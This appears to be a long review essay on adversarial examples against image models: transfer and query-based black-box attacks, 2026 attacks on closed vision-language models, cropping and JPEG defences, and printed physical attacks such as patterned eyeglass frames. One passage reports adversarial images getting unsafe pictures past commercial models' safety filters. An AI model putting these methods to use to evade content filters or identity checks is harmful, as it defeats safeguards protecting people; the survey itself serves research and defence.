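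Papernot and colleagues also found that hiding a model's gradients from the attacker is a poor defence. Some defences of the time left a model with gradients that were little help to an attacker, a situation the researchers called gradient masking. They tested one digit classifier whose training included adversarial examples with ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, a one-step attack using the classifier's own weights succeeded 10.12% of the time, while the same attack using a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time, because the substitute still had informative gradients. When the training examples had ε = 0.3, the rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%. That defence also stopped attackers without the weights, at least for changes up to that size, because it had changed how the model classified the altered digits.

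### Large networks and chosen labels

It remained unclear whether these attacks would work on a commercial system that recognises ordinary photographs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 photographs that five large ImageNet networks all classified correctly, made adversarial examples from them on one network, and tested these on the other four.

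When any wrong label counted as a success, between 61% and 95% of the images transferred, depending on the pair of networks. The average root-mean-square distortion was about 23 brightness levels, which is about thirteen times the distortion in the "ostrich" pictures of 2013 and probably more than Luo and colleagues would have called slightly visible. Distortions below 2 levels were enough to fool the network that the images were made on, but these images transferred poorly. The two ImageNet studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest. An outsider could fool a large network fairly reliably, but only by changing the picture more.

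When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the second network gave it for only 0% to 4% of the images, and larger distortions didn't help. The fast gradient methods rarely produced the chosen label even on the network whose gradient they used. To explain why, Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along one network's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded the label at each point of the resulting plane. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane, so an attack that searches along a single line will miss most targets.

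They then attacked several networks at once. With k networks whose probabilities for the chosen label y* are p₁ to pₖ, the attacker looks for the image x* that will

minimise −log(α₁p₁(y* | x*) + … + αₖpₖ(y* | x*)) + λ·d(x, x*)

where the weights α add up to 1 and d measures the distance from the original image. In the experiments the weights were equal and λ was 0, so only the step size and the number of steps kept the distortion down. The idea is that a perturbation that works on four different networks probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them.

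For each test, they made the images on four networks and tried them on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images. The lowest figure was for GoogLeNet and the highest for ResNet-50, which closely resembled two of the other four networks. In the untargeted version, the fifth network misclassified 94% to 100% of the images, which were less distorted than before (about 17 levels).

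Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights, so the same direction causes errors in all of them. The large networks don't fit this explanation well, since their gradients at the same image were almost at right angles. But in the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, the regions where the networks gave the correct label had similar outlines. Both findings can be true because a very small step along one network's gradient has little effect on another network, while a longer step leaves the correct region of both. This would also explain why attacks have repeatedly needed larger perturbations to transfer.

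The last test was on Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. Unlike the digit classifiers on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, this was the company's own model, with a different set of labels. Liu and colleagues had no inside knowledge of it and didn't know its training data. They submitted images made on public networks, without building a substitute from Clarifai's answers, and most of the untargeted ones worked. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the targeted images made on a single network, but labels close to the intended one to only 2%. For images made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai labeled one picture of a pug, whose target was "sea lion", as "sea seal" and "ocean". Each figure rests on 100 images, and the researchers judged by eye what counted as close.

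### Estimating the gradient from answers

Transfer relies on another model being similar enough to the target. An attacker who can send the target many queries doesn't need a similar model, because they can estimate the gradient from the target's outputs. The simplest method is to raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the probabilities of the chosen label. An Inception image has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, estimating one gradient takes more than half a million queries.

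Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They drew a pattern of random noise u, added a little of it to the image, subtracted the same amount, and compared the two probabilities. If adding the noise raises the probability of the chosen label, the pattern points partly along the gradient, and if subtracting it does, the pattern points partly the other way. Averaged over n patterns, the estimate is

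g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ·[P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

where P is the probability of the chosen label and σ sets how much noise to add. The attacker then uses g in an ordinary iterative attack. The estimate is rough, but the iterative attack uses only the sign of each entry and has many steps in which errors can average out.

Many services return less than a full list of probabilities. If the attacker sees only the top label and its score, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually changes it toward the original image while keeping the target label on top. If the service returns no scores, the attacker adds random noise to the current image many times, counts how often the target label stays on top, and uses that count in place of the score.

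Ilyas and colleagues tested all three versions on Inception v3, with randomly chosen target labels and ε of about 13. They quoted Clarifai's price for its nudity detector, $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after a free allowance. The last column of the table shows what the median attack would cost at that price, ignoring the free queries.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost per image |
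|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

With enough queries, an attacker who saw only the model's output probabilities could do almost as well as one who had its weights. When the service returned only a label, the same attack was still possible but took more than two hundred times as many queries.

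Ilyas and colleagues also made a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only a few of its several thousand labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their images took about 20,000 queries. That would cost $30 at the price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries given in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020). The cost would not deter many attackers, but 20,000 nearly identical pictures from one account are easy to notice. The 2020 paper considers even 10,000 queries a huge number in practice and limits its own attack to 2,000.

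The methods also differ in how many queries they need. An attacker can train a substitute with a few hundred or a few thousand queries, then use it to make any number of adversarial images without querying the target again. Estimating gradients takes new queries for each image. Perturbations made with public models need no queries, so the defender sees nothing before the attack itself.

### Closed models in 2026

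The obvious targets today are large vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. Companies sell access to the best of them but keep the weights secret. These models have no fixed list of labels, so researchers have had to redefine a targeted attack as altering one photograph until the model describes it as if it were a second, unrelated photograph.

The attacker works on open image encoders, usually versions of CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The attacker changes the source picture until its numbers resemble those of the target picture. Many vision-language models contain an encoder of this kind, which is one reason to expect the attack to transfer to a closed model. A language model then compares the closed model's descriptions of the altered picture and of the target. A similarity score of about 0.5 or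 more counts as success.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), this succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The attack kept the perturbation within ε = 16 and made no queries to the targets. It used three versions of CLIP, and each image took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card. Earlier attacks had mostly matched the output of the encoder's final layer. Nie and colleagues matched several late layers, and compared the picture with captions as well as with the target image. They also switched off random parts of the encoders at each step, so that the perturbation could not depend on small details of one network. Without the random variation, the success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%.

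Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, reached similar figures with a different method. They matched small regions of the two pictures as well as the whole, and varied brightness and colour while computing the perturbation. At the same ε, the attack averaged 75.0% on six commercial models. In August 2026 they added five newer models and got an average of 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack was somewhat less effective on the newer GPT and Claude models than on their predecessors, but somewhat more effective on the newer Gemini model.

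Each group reports that its own attack is the best, which is a reason for some caution. But both groups also ran the same six older attacks on GPT-5.4, and their results for each attack differ by less than nine percentage points, so the measurements seem reasonably repeatable. A third group's attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

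Success rates depend heavily on the choice of attack. Two methods published in 2025, Chain of Attack and AnyAttack, had average success rates of 0.6% and 2.1% on the ten models that Nie and colleagues tested. Someone who judged the closed models by those two attacks would have concluded that chosen wrong answers don't transfer, as someone could have in 2016 from single-network attacks.

Reasoning and image filtering have turned out to be weak obstacles to these attacks. A model that reasons for longer might detect that something is wrong with the picture, but when Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to high, the success rate rose from 64% to 70%. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that even an older attack succeeded between 27.7% and 51.1% of the time on the reasoning versions of three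 other commercial models. When Jia and colleagues passed their images through six kinds of filter before submitting them, success fell from 85.5% to an average of 68.8%. JPEG compression lowered it by only about five points.

The attacker may not need to compute a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes one perturbation for each target that worked on 61.7% of new pictures shown to GPT-4o, an older model. The best comparable method reached 38.0%. One skilled person could compute such a pattern and give it to people who know nothing about gradients.

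### What the weights are still worth

White-box results still overstate what an outsider can do, mainly when the change must be very small or the output must be exact. With the weights of an ImageNet classifier, Carlini and Wagner needed to change only the lowest bit of each pixel value. In 2026, attackers without access to the target model need changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel and still fail on about a quarter to a third of their pictures. With a limit of 8 levels (ε = 8), Nie and colleagues had a success rate of 47.7% on six models. The comparison is loose because the recent attacks target vision-language models rather than classifiers, but the gap is large. It was once larger. The images that made Clarifai return a label close to the intended one 18% of the time had an average distortion of about 30 levels, nearly twice the maximum that the recent attacks allow for any pixel.

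The recent tests also set a looser standard for success than making the model output a chosen label. The model only has to describe roughly the same subject as the target picture, and the attacker can't dictate its words. Attacks that try to control behaviour more closely have transferred poorly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) discusses pictures optimised to make a vision-language model ignore its safety rules. They worked on the models they were made for but showed little or no transfer to others, even when optimised on eight models together. For this kind of attack, white-box success is very weak evidence that a picture will work on a closed model.

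On the other hand, a failure rate of a third protects a public service less than it seems to, because an attacker can submit the finished picture once, see whether it works, and make another if it doesn't. Many attackers also don't need a particular answer. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter only needs the filter to label it "safe". Nie and colleagues tried this with violent, sexual, shocking and illegal content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the original pictures as unsafe, but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

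## Early evidence that cropping and rescaling undo the effect, 2015 to 2016

When an attacker's image reaches the model through a camera, the framing differs slightly each time, so the perturbation lands on different pixels and at a different size. In November 2015, Luo and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on a large scale. They were looking for a defence and worked entirely in software.

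### Running the network on part of the picture

They called their method foveation, after the fovea, the small part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. It crops the picture to one region and resizes that region to the network's usual input size. If the region contains the object, the network receives the same object, larger and in a different place. The eye blurs the area around its focus instead of cropping it out, an effect that *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) imitated.

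Luo and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation of each ImageNet validation image that pushed the correct class out of a network's top five answers, once with L-BFGS and once with the sign of the gradient. They then cropped each altered image to the object, using a rectangle drawn by a human annotator, and ran the network again. The table gives the top-five accuracy.

| Network | Unaltered | L-BFGS attack | Same, after the crop | Sign attack | Same, after the crop |
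|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 0.1% | 68.6% |

A working system has no annotator to draw the rectangle, so Luo and colleagues also used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look. They used it to select three regions of each image and averaged each network's outputs over them. After the L-BFGS attack, accuracy with this method was 70.8% for AlexNet, 78.8% for GoogLeNet and 81.6% for VGG.

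The table slightly overstates how well cropping undoes the attacks. Cropping also removes distracting background, which raised accuracy on unaltered pictures to 81.9%, 89.4% and 91.2%. After the L-BFGS attack, VGG's accuracy with cropping was still almost nine points lower than on cropped, unaltered pictures.

To test whether the loss of background explained the recovery, Luo and colleagues computed new perturbations on pictures already cropped to the object. Then they moved the edges of the crop slightly, so that about 12% of the new picture was background. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, and the other two networks recovered to more than 80%. The first crop had left hardly any background to remove, so most of the recovery must have come from moving the perturbation.

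### Why the object survives and the perturbation doesn't

Luo and colleagues found that scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of a perturbation close to a photograph, but that the networks were not linear everywhere. If they were, a perturbation would add the same amount to a score whatever picture it was on. When the researchers fed the networks the perturbations alone, the scores had no relation to the perturbations' effect on the photographs. A perturbation restricted to the object did nearly as much damage as the full one, while accuracy was about 40 points higher when only the background part remained.

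Their first hypothesis was therefore that networks are locally linear around recognised objects and may be non-linear elsewhere. They suggested this is because the networks' basic units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Where an object has already activated the units, small changes in their input produce proportional changes in their output.

Let T be the crop and η the perturbation. Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so T is linear too, and the score after the crop splits into two terms:

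f(T(x + η)) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(η)

Here w holds the slopes of the score near the picture. The first term comes from the object, and the crop hardly affects it, because networks learn from photographs that show objects in many positions and sizes. The second term comes from the perturbation. According to the second hypothesis, the networks' tolerance of shifts and rescaling does not extend to perturbations, which look nothing like objects. When Luo and colleagues measured the two terms separately, the crop changed the perturbation's contribution more than the object's.

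This also means that the networks tolerated shifts in only some inputs. If shifting an input never changed a network's answer, a shifted adversarial example would fool it just as well as the original.

### A shift of one pixel

A toy case shows how a tiny movement can have such a large effect. Suppose the score of a wrong class depends on a row of 200 pixels whose weights alternate between +0.01 and −0.01. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by ε, matching the sign of its weight, so each pixel raises the score by 0.01ε and the whole row raises it by 2ε. If the altered row then moves one pixel to the right, every +ε lands on a negative weight and every −ε on a positive one, except at the edge, so the perturbation lowers the score by about 2ε.

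If the weights change sign only every eight pixels, the perturbation does too. After the same shift, the perturbation still has the same sign as the weights at seven pixels in each block and the opposite sign at one, so it keeps (7 − 1)/8 = 75% of its effect, or 1.5ε.

Enlarging the row by 1% from its centre moves the outermost pixels by one pixel and the rest by less. The fine pattern still helps the attacker near the centre but works against the attacker near the ends, so its effects roughly cancel. The coarse pattern keeps about 88% of its effect, but a shift of eight pixels reverses it, and cropping a photograph to its object can easily move pixels further than that.

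Early perturbations seem to have been finely patterned. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) found that slightly blurring adversarial digits cut one small network's error rate from 99.9% to 43.5%. They concluded that most of the perturbation was in fine detail. Photographs could be just as sensitive to small changes. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) restored the correct label of one adversarial cat picture by enlarging it by a factor of only 1.002.

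### Larger perturbations

Cropping recovered only part of the lost accuracy when Luo and colleagues used larger perturbations. With L-BFGS perturbations averaging 5.3 brightness levels per pixel, about a third of the level they judged slightly visible, the three networks' accuracy was between 11.7% and 16.2%. Cropping to the object raised it to 54.0% for AlexNet, 59.7% for GoogLeNet and 51.8% for VGG, which is 28 to 39 points below their accuracy on the same crops without a perturbation. The sign method gave similar results when it changed each value by 5.3 levels.

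They also measured how much a minimum-size perturbation had to grow to cause an error after the crop. For L-BFGS, the factor was 14.4 on AlexNet, 25.9 on GoogLeNet and 17.2 on VGG. The paper's text gives "about 5 times", which doesn't match its table. For the sign method, the factors were 6.2, 6.3 and 5.0.

If a network responds linearly to perturbations, one that must be 14 times larger to work after the crop has kept about one fourteenth of its effect. By this estimate, the crop left 4% to 7% of the effect of the L-BFGS perturbations and 16% to 20% of the effect of the sign perturbations. These figures are rough because the networks become less linear as perturbations grow.

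The factor of 14 applies only to an attacker who computes the perturbation for the whole picture and then scales it up. When Luo and colleagues computed perturbations directly on the cropped pictures, accuracy fell to between 1.8% and 3.1%, so the cropped pictures were still easy to attack for anyone who knew the crop.

### Noise, blur and compression

The following year, Graese and colleagues tested each of their simulated scanner effects separately. They used minimum-perturbation adversarial digits made with either the fast gradient sign method or the raw gradient, which produces less visible changes. The table shows how many of these digits the network classified correctly after each transformation, and its accuracy on ordinary digits.

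| Transformation | Sign method | Raw gradient | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 28.4% | 57.8% | 98.95% |
| Slight blur | 58.6% | 64.8% | 98.7% |
| Shift by one pixel | 65.3% | 68.3% | 94.95% |
| Crop from 28 to 27 pixels, then enlarge | 78.3% | 76.2% | 98.35% |
| All four | 79.7% | 71.3% | 97.7% |
| Combined answer from five crops | 90.9% | 81.7% | 98.7% |

Trimming one row and one column helped far more than adding noise, probably because noise leaves the perturbation in place, while cropping shifts it out of alignment with the model's weights. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, had already found adversarial images fairly resistant to noise. They tested 125 adversarial photographs, with 100 noisy copies of each at every noise level. Removing the wrong labels completely took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation.

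Graese and colleagues also ran a first test on photographs, applying all four changes to 15,000 adversarial images for GoogLeNet. The correct class came first for 63% of them and was in the top five for 90%.

JPEG compression is another common change to images. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, usually more heavily for the fine ones. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked the OverFeat network with the fast gradient sign method, then saved the altered images as JPEGs at quality 75 out of 100. OverFeat's top answer was correct for 58% of the unaltered images.

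| ε | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In one example with ε = 1, OverFeat labelled a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, "rock crab" with probability 0.93 before compression and "agama" with probability 0.96 after it. At ε = 10, compression helped little, even though the perturbation was still barely visible to an untrained eye. Kurakin and colleagues ran their own software tests of blur, noise and JPEG that summer and also found this method's perturbations fairly resilient.

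Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the same size would also undo the effect. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image with ε = 1, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the image. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the structure of the compression mattered. They thought a perturbation might push a picture out of the set of images that JPEG can produce, and that compression might pull it back. This explanation fits the results for small perturbations better than those for large ones, and they said they did not yet understand the effect. Rounding may explain part of it, since it can erase a weak pattern completely but leave a strong one nearly intact.

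### Perturbations with nothing to spare

The highest recovery rates came from perturbations that were barely strong enough to change the label. A minimum-size perturbation leaves an image right at the decision boundary, so in the linear account, a transformation that removes even 1% of the perturbation's effect without changing the object restores the correct label. A high recovery rate therefore shows that the transformation weakened the perturbation, but gives little indication of how much. In the toy case, the coarse pattern that keeps 75% of its effect would fail if it had been barely strong enough to begin with, but would still work if the attacker had made it a little over a third larger.

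A result from Graese and colleagues shows how little it took to undo the effect. They trained their network further on a mixture of ordinary and transformed digits, then tested it on the sign-method images without transforming them. It read 56.9% of them correctly, because those images had only just fooled the earlier version. The JPEG experiment is less open to the objection that its images barely fooled the network, since it used the same ε for every image. In that experiment, the recovery shrank quickly as ε rose.

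The attackers in these tests also hadn't prepared for the transformation. Gu and Rigazio had pointed out this problem in December 2014. They trained a network to clean adversarial digits before classification, and it removed at least 90% of the errors. But the cleaner and the classifier together form one larger network, and an attacker can compute gradients through both. Gu and Rigazio's attack on the combined network succeeded with smaller changes than before. For one classifier, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They warned that the same approach would work against any preprocessing, including blur.

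Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017; first version posted March 2016) wanted to use adversarial images as CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites set to keep out automated programs. In *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, they needed images that would survive filtering, because a program could try to clean the image first. An ordinary median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored the correct label for 60.8% of images made with the fast gradient sign method.

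They then put the filter inside the attack. The program made an adversarial image, filtered it and checked the label. If the correct label had returned, the program increased the step size and tried again. By design, all 1,000 finished images were still misclassified after median filtering, but six other filters also restored the correct label for at most 0.3% of them. The perturbations were more noticeable, though people could still recognise the objects. Filtering sometimes changed the chosen wrong label to a different wrong one. In one example, the network labelled a sheepdog as a tandem bicycle before filtering and as a chain-link fence afterwards.

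Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who prepares for a crop, and argued that the defender can always use a different one. Their tests with shifted crops support this against an attacker who prepared for a single crop, but they did not test one who had prepared for many. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) did not test such an attacker either. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, they averaged a network's predictions over 30 random crops. The network classified 40% to 60% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 76% of ordinary ones, but the attacker knew only the network's weights and was unaware of the crops. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how to defeat several defences, including ones that relied on such randomness.

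Later attackers built these transformations into their methods. *Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance* (2021) computes one perturbation over several cropped copies of a picture. Cropping the edges hardly changes a network's answer on an ordinary photograph, so each copy remains useful to the attacker. Luo and colleagues had relied on the same tolerance for defence.

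JPEG is harder to include because its rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which blocks the gradient. Shin and Song used a smooth approximation of JPEG, but *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) objects that their attacker has to know the compression quality in advance. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses adversarial perturbations to protect people's photographs from use in deepfakes. It rounds the values as usual when compressing the picture but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, so the optimisation shifts the perturbation into the coarser patterns that compression preserves.

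## Printing and photographing adversarial images, 2016

Software tests of cropping, blur and noise only imitate what a camera does. In mid-2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, the network whose weights they had used to compute the perturbations. They did nothing to prepare the images for the camera, so they regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could achieve.

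### From file to paper and back

The procedure had five steps:

1. Put several pairs of pictures on a page, each pair consisting of a clean image and its adversarial version, and add a QR code in each corner. Save the page without lossy compression.
2. Print it at 600 dots per inch.
3. Photograph it by hand in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the paper.
4. Let software find the four QR codes, stretch the photo until the codes are in their known positions, and cut out each picture as a square of its original size.
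5. Run Inception v3 on the cut-out pictures and on the original files.

The researchers discarded the whole photo if the software missed any of the four codes. They usually lost 3% to 6% of the images this way, and never more than 10%.

The researchers deliberately left the lighting, distance and angle uncontrolled, because such variation might destroy perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. But using the QR codes to correct the photos removed much of the variation in position and size. This probably helped the attacker, since a shift of one pixel can undo a finely patterned perturbation. Road signs have no QR codes around them, so an attack on a car's camera would not have this help.

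Kurakin and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the least-likely-class method, each with ε set to 2, 4, 8 and 16. They stopped at 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. For each of the twelve combinations, they used two sets of 102 images, one drawn at random and one selected. They selected images that the network classified correctly when clean but misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.8 when altered, with the correct class outside the top five. The selected set represents an attacker who can choose the picture and confirm that the attack works on a copy of the network before printing it.

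### The destruction rate

To measure how many attacks the camera undid, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate:

d = Σ C(Xₖ, yₖ)·[1 − C(Aₖ, yₖ)]·C(T(Aₖ), yₖ) / Σ C(Xₖ, yₖ)·[1 − C(Aₖ, yₖ)]

Xₖ is a clean image, Aₖ is its adversarial version, yₖ is the correct class, and T is the transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. C is 1 if the network assigns the image that class and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the adversarial images that fooled the network as digital files, excluding those whose clean version it already misclassified. The numerator counts how many of these the network classifies correctly after the transformation.

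Every image in the selected set counts toward d. For the fast method at ε = 16, the published percentages are consistent with 99 images remaining after the cropping step. The network classified 5 of them correctly, so d = 5/99, or 5.1%. For the least-likely-class method, it classified 84 of 96 correctly, so d = 87.5%.

| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
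| Fast | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Fast | Selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | Selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

The samples are small. The 12.5% for the fast method comes from about 50 images, so its sampling error is around nine points either way, which is far too little to explain the 60-point difference from the least-likely-class method.

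A destruction rate can stay below 100% even when the attack no longer has any effect, because the network also misclassifies some photographs of clean images. In the selected set at ε = 2, it correctly classified 93.1% of the photographed least-likely-class images and 92.2% of the photographed clean ones, so the perturbation had no measurable effect. At ε = 16, the figures were 87.5% and 95.8%, so the attack lowered accuracy by about eight points. With the fast method at ε = 16, the network correctly classified 5.1% of the photographed adversarial images and 81.8% of the clean ones.

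### Why the stronger digital attack was the weaker physical one

On the randomly chosen image files at ε = 16, the least-likely-class method reduced the network's accuracy to 1.0%, while the cruder fast method reduced it only to 36.3%. After the images were printed and photographed, accuracy was almost unchanged for the fast method, at 36.4%, but rose to 60.0% for the least-likely-class method, which had lost most of its effect.

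Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods exploit subtler perturbations, which a camera is more likely to destroy. The fast method computes every pixel's change in a single step, without accounting for the changes to other pixels. An iterative attack computes each later step from the image produced by the earlier ones, so the changes are adjusted to one another. The resulting pattern is finer, and many pixels change by less than the allowed maximum. Printing and photographing alter all the pixel values slightly, which tends to remove an effect that depends on their exact combination.

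The choice of target class may also matter. The basic iterative method takes the same small steps as the least-likely-class method but doesn't aim at a particular class, and its destruction rate of 40.4% is between those of the other two methods. So the small steps probably cause part of the loss, and aiming at a very unlikely class probably causes another part.

Kurakin and colleagues expected adversarial images that fooled the network with high confidence to be more likely to survive printing and photographing. Selecting such images did help the fast method, lowering its destruction rate at ε = 16 from 12.5% to 5.1%. But it made the results worse for the two iterative methods, whose destruction rates rose from 40.4% to 60.0% and from 72.2% to 87.5%. They concluded that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through fine adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed.

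The contrast between 5.1% and 87.5% is somewhat exaggerated because the two figures come from different pictures. The network had classified all the clean files in both sets correctly, but it misclassified 18.2% of the clean photographs in the fast method's set and only 4.2% in the other. The fast method is weak on files, so it probably caused confident errors mainly on pictures that were already hard for the network to classify. Still, the 14-point difference between the clean photographs is small compared with the 82-point difference between the attacks.

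The fast method at ε = 16 was the most effective of the twelve combinations of method and ε for an attacker with an ordinary printer. In the random sample, the network misclassified nearly two thirds of the photographed adversarial images, compared with a fifth of the clean ones. For about a third of the adversarial images, the correct class wasn't among the network's top five predictions.

### Brightness, contrast, blur, noise and JPEG

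Printing and photographing change a picture in several ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues used software to apply five changes to the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε = 16.

Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80% or 90% of the attacks made with the iterative methods. No transformation undid every attack, and the fast method was again the most robust.

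The linear account explains most of this. Making a picture brighter adds the same amount to every pixel value, which leaves the perturbation unchanged except where values hit the limit of 255. Raising the contrast multiplies the object and the perturbation by the same factor, so their relative strength stays the same. But blur and compression change the perturbation, and noise adds a second pattern to it.

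The list leaves out cropping, shifting, rotation and rescaling, although cropping and shifting had restored the most labels in the software tests of 2015 and 2016. The photographs didn't properly test these changes either, because the researchers didn't seek out extreme angles or lighting and used the QR codes to straighten every page. The experiment shows that adversarial images can still work after being printed and photographed with a phone when the framing is nearly right. It provides little evidence about whether they work when the camera moves closer or views them from the side.

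### A phone app, and the question of the chosen label

The main experiment assumed that the attacker had the network's weights. In a version of the paper from autumn 2016, Kurakin and colleagues added a demonstration that did not use the target network's weights. They held printed images up to the TensorFlow Camera Demo, an open-source phone app that runs a different network. The app recognised the clean print of a washing machine as "washer" and misclassified two adversarial versions. This combined transfer between networks with a physical attack, but the demonstration used several prints and the paper gives no success rate for it. Kurakin and colleagues also showed the effect live at GeekPwn, a hacking contest.

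*Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* points out another gap. The paper doesn't report whether the photographs got the same wrong labels as the files, which matters if an attacker wants one particular mistake. The destruction rate doesn't show this, because it only measures how often the correct label comes back. The blogger guessed that the wrong label probably stayed the same. But in tests by Osadchy and colleagues, filtering sometimes replaced one wrong label with another, so a camera might too.

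### Glasses designed for the printer

In October 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime* described printed eyeglass frames whose pattern made a face recognition network mistake the wearer for a person the attacker had chosen. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had submitted the work to a conference before the phone experiment became public. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, credits the two studies together with starting the discussion of physical attacks.

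Sharif and colleagues first attacked face pictures digitally, allowing changes to any pixel of the face. All attempts succeeded, with an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. They then found that printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. They concluded that such a faint pattern would be unlikely to work on a real face, even if someone could apply it there.

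Most of the fast method's images survived printing even though their pixels had been changed by at most 16 levels, so the size of a perturbation doesn't alone determine whether it survives. Part of a printer's error is probably an overall shift in brightness or contrast, which hardly affects a perturbation, but 1.7 levels left very little margin.

Their solution was to change few pixels by a lot. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face picture, and within that area any colour was allowed. The attacker looks for one colouring r that works on a whole set X of photographs of the wearer:

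minimise Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r), summed over all x in X

where t is the person to be impersonated. To avoid recognition without choosing a new identity, the attacker instead raises the loss for the wearer's own name. Using about 30 photographs stops the pattern from depending on one pose or expression. At every step the program also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, because glasses slip.

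TV stands for total variation, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √[(rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

Keeping the differences between adjacent pixels small favours smooth patches over fine patterns. A camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences accurately, and smooth patches also look more like ordinary coloured frames.

NPS is the non-printability score. A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show, so Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the colours they got to a representative set P of 30. The score of a pixel with colour q is the product of its distances to all of them:

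NPS(q) = Π |q − p|, over all p in P

If q is one of the printable colours, one factor is zero, so the score is zero. Suppose a printer could produce only two greys, 0.1 and 0.9. A pixel of 0.9 would score 0.8 × 0 = 0. A pixel of 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the optimisation would push that pixel towards 0.1 or 0.9.

Even a printable colour may come out wrong. As a last step, the researchers recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever one came out closest to the colour they wanted. They printed the result on glossy paper with an inkjet printer, for about $0.22 a pair, and stuck it to real frames.

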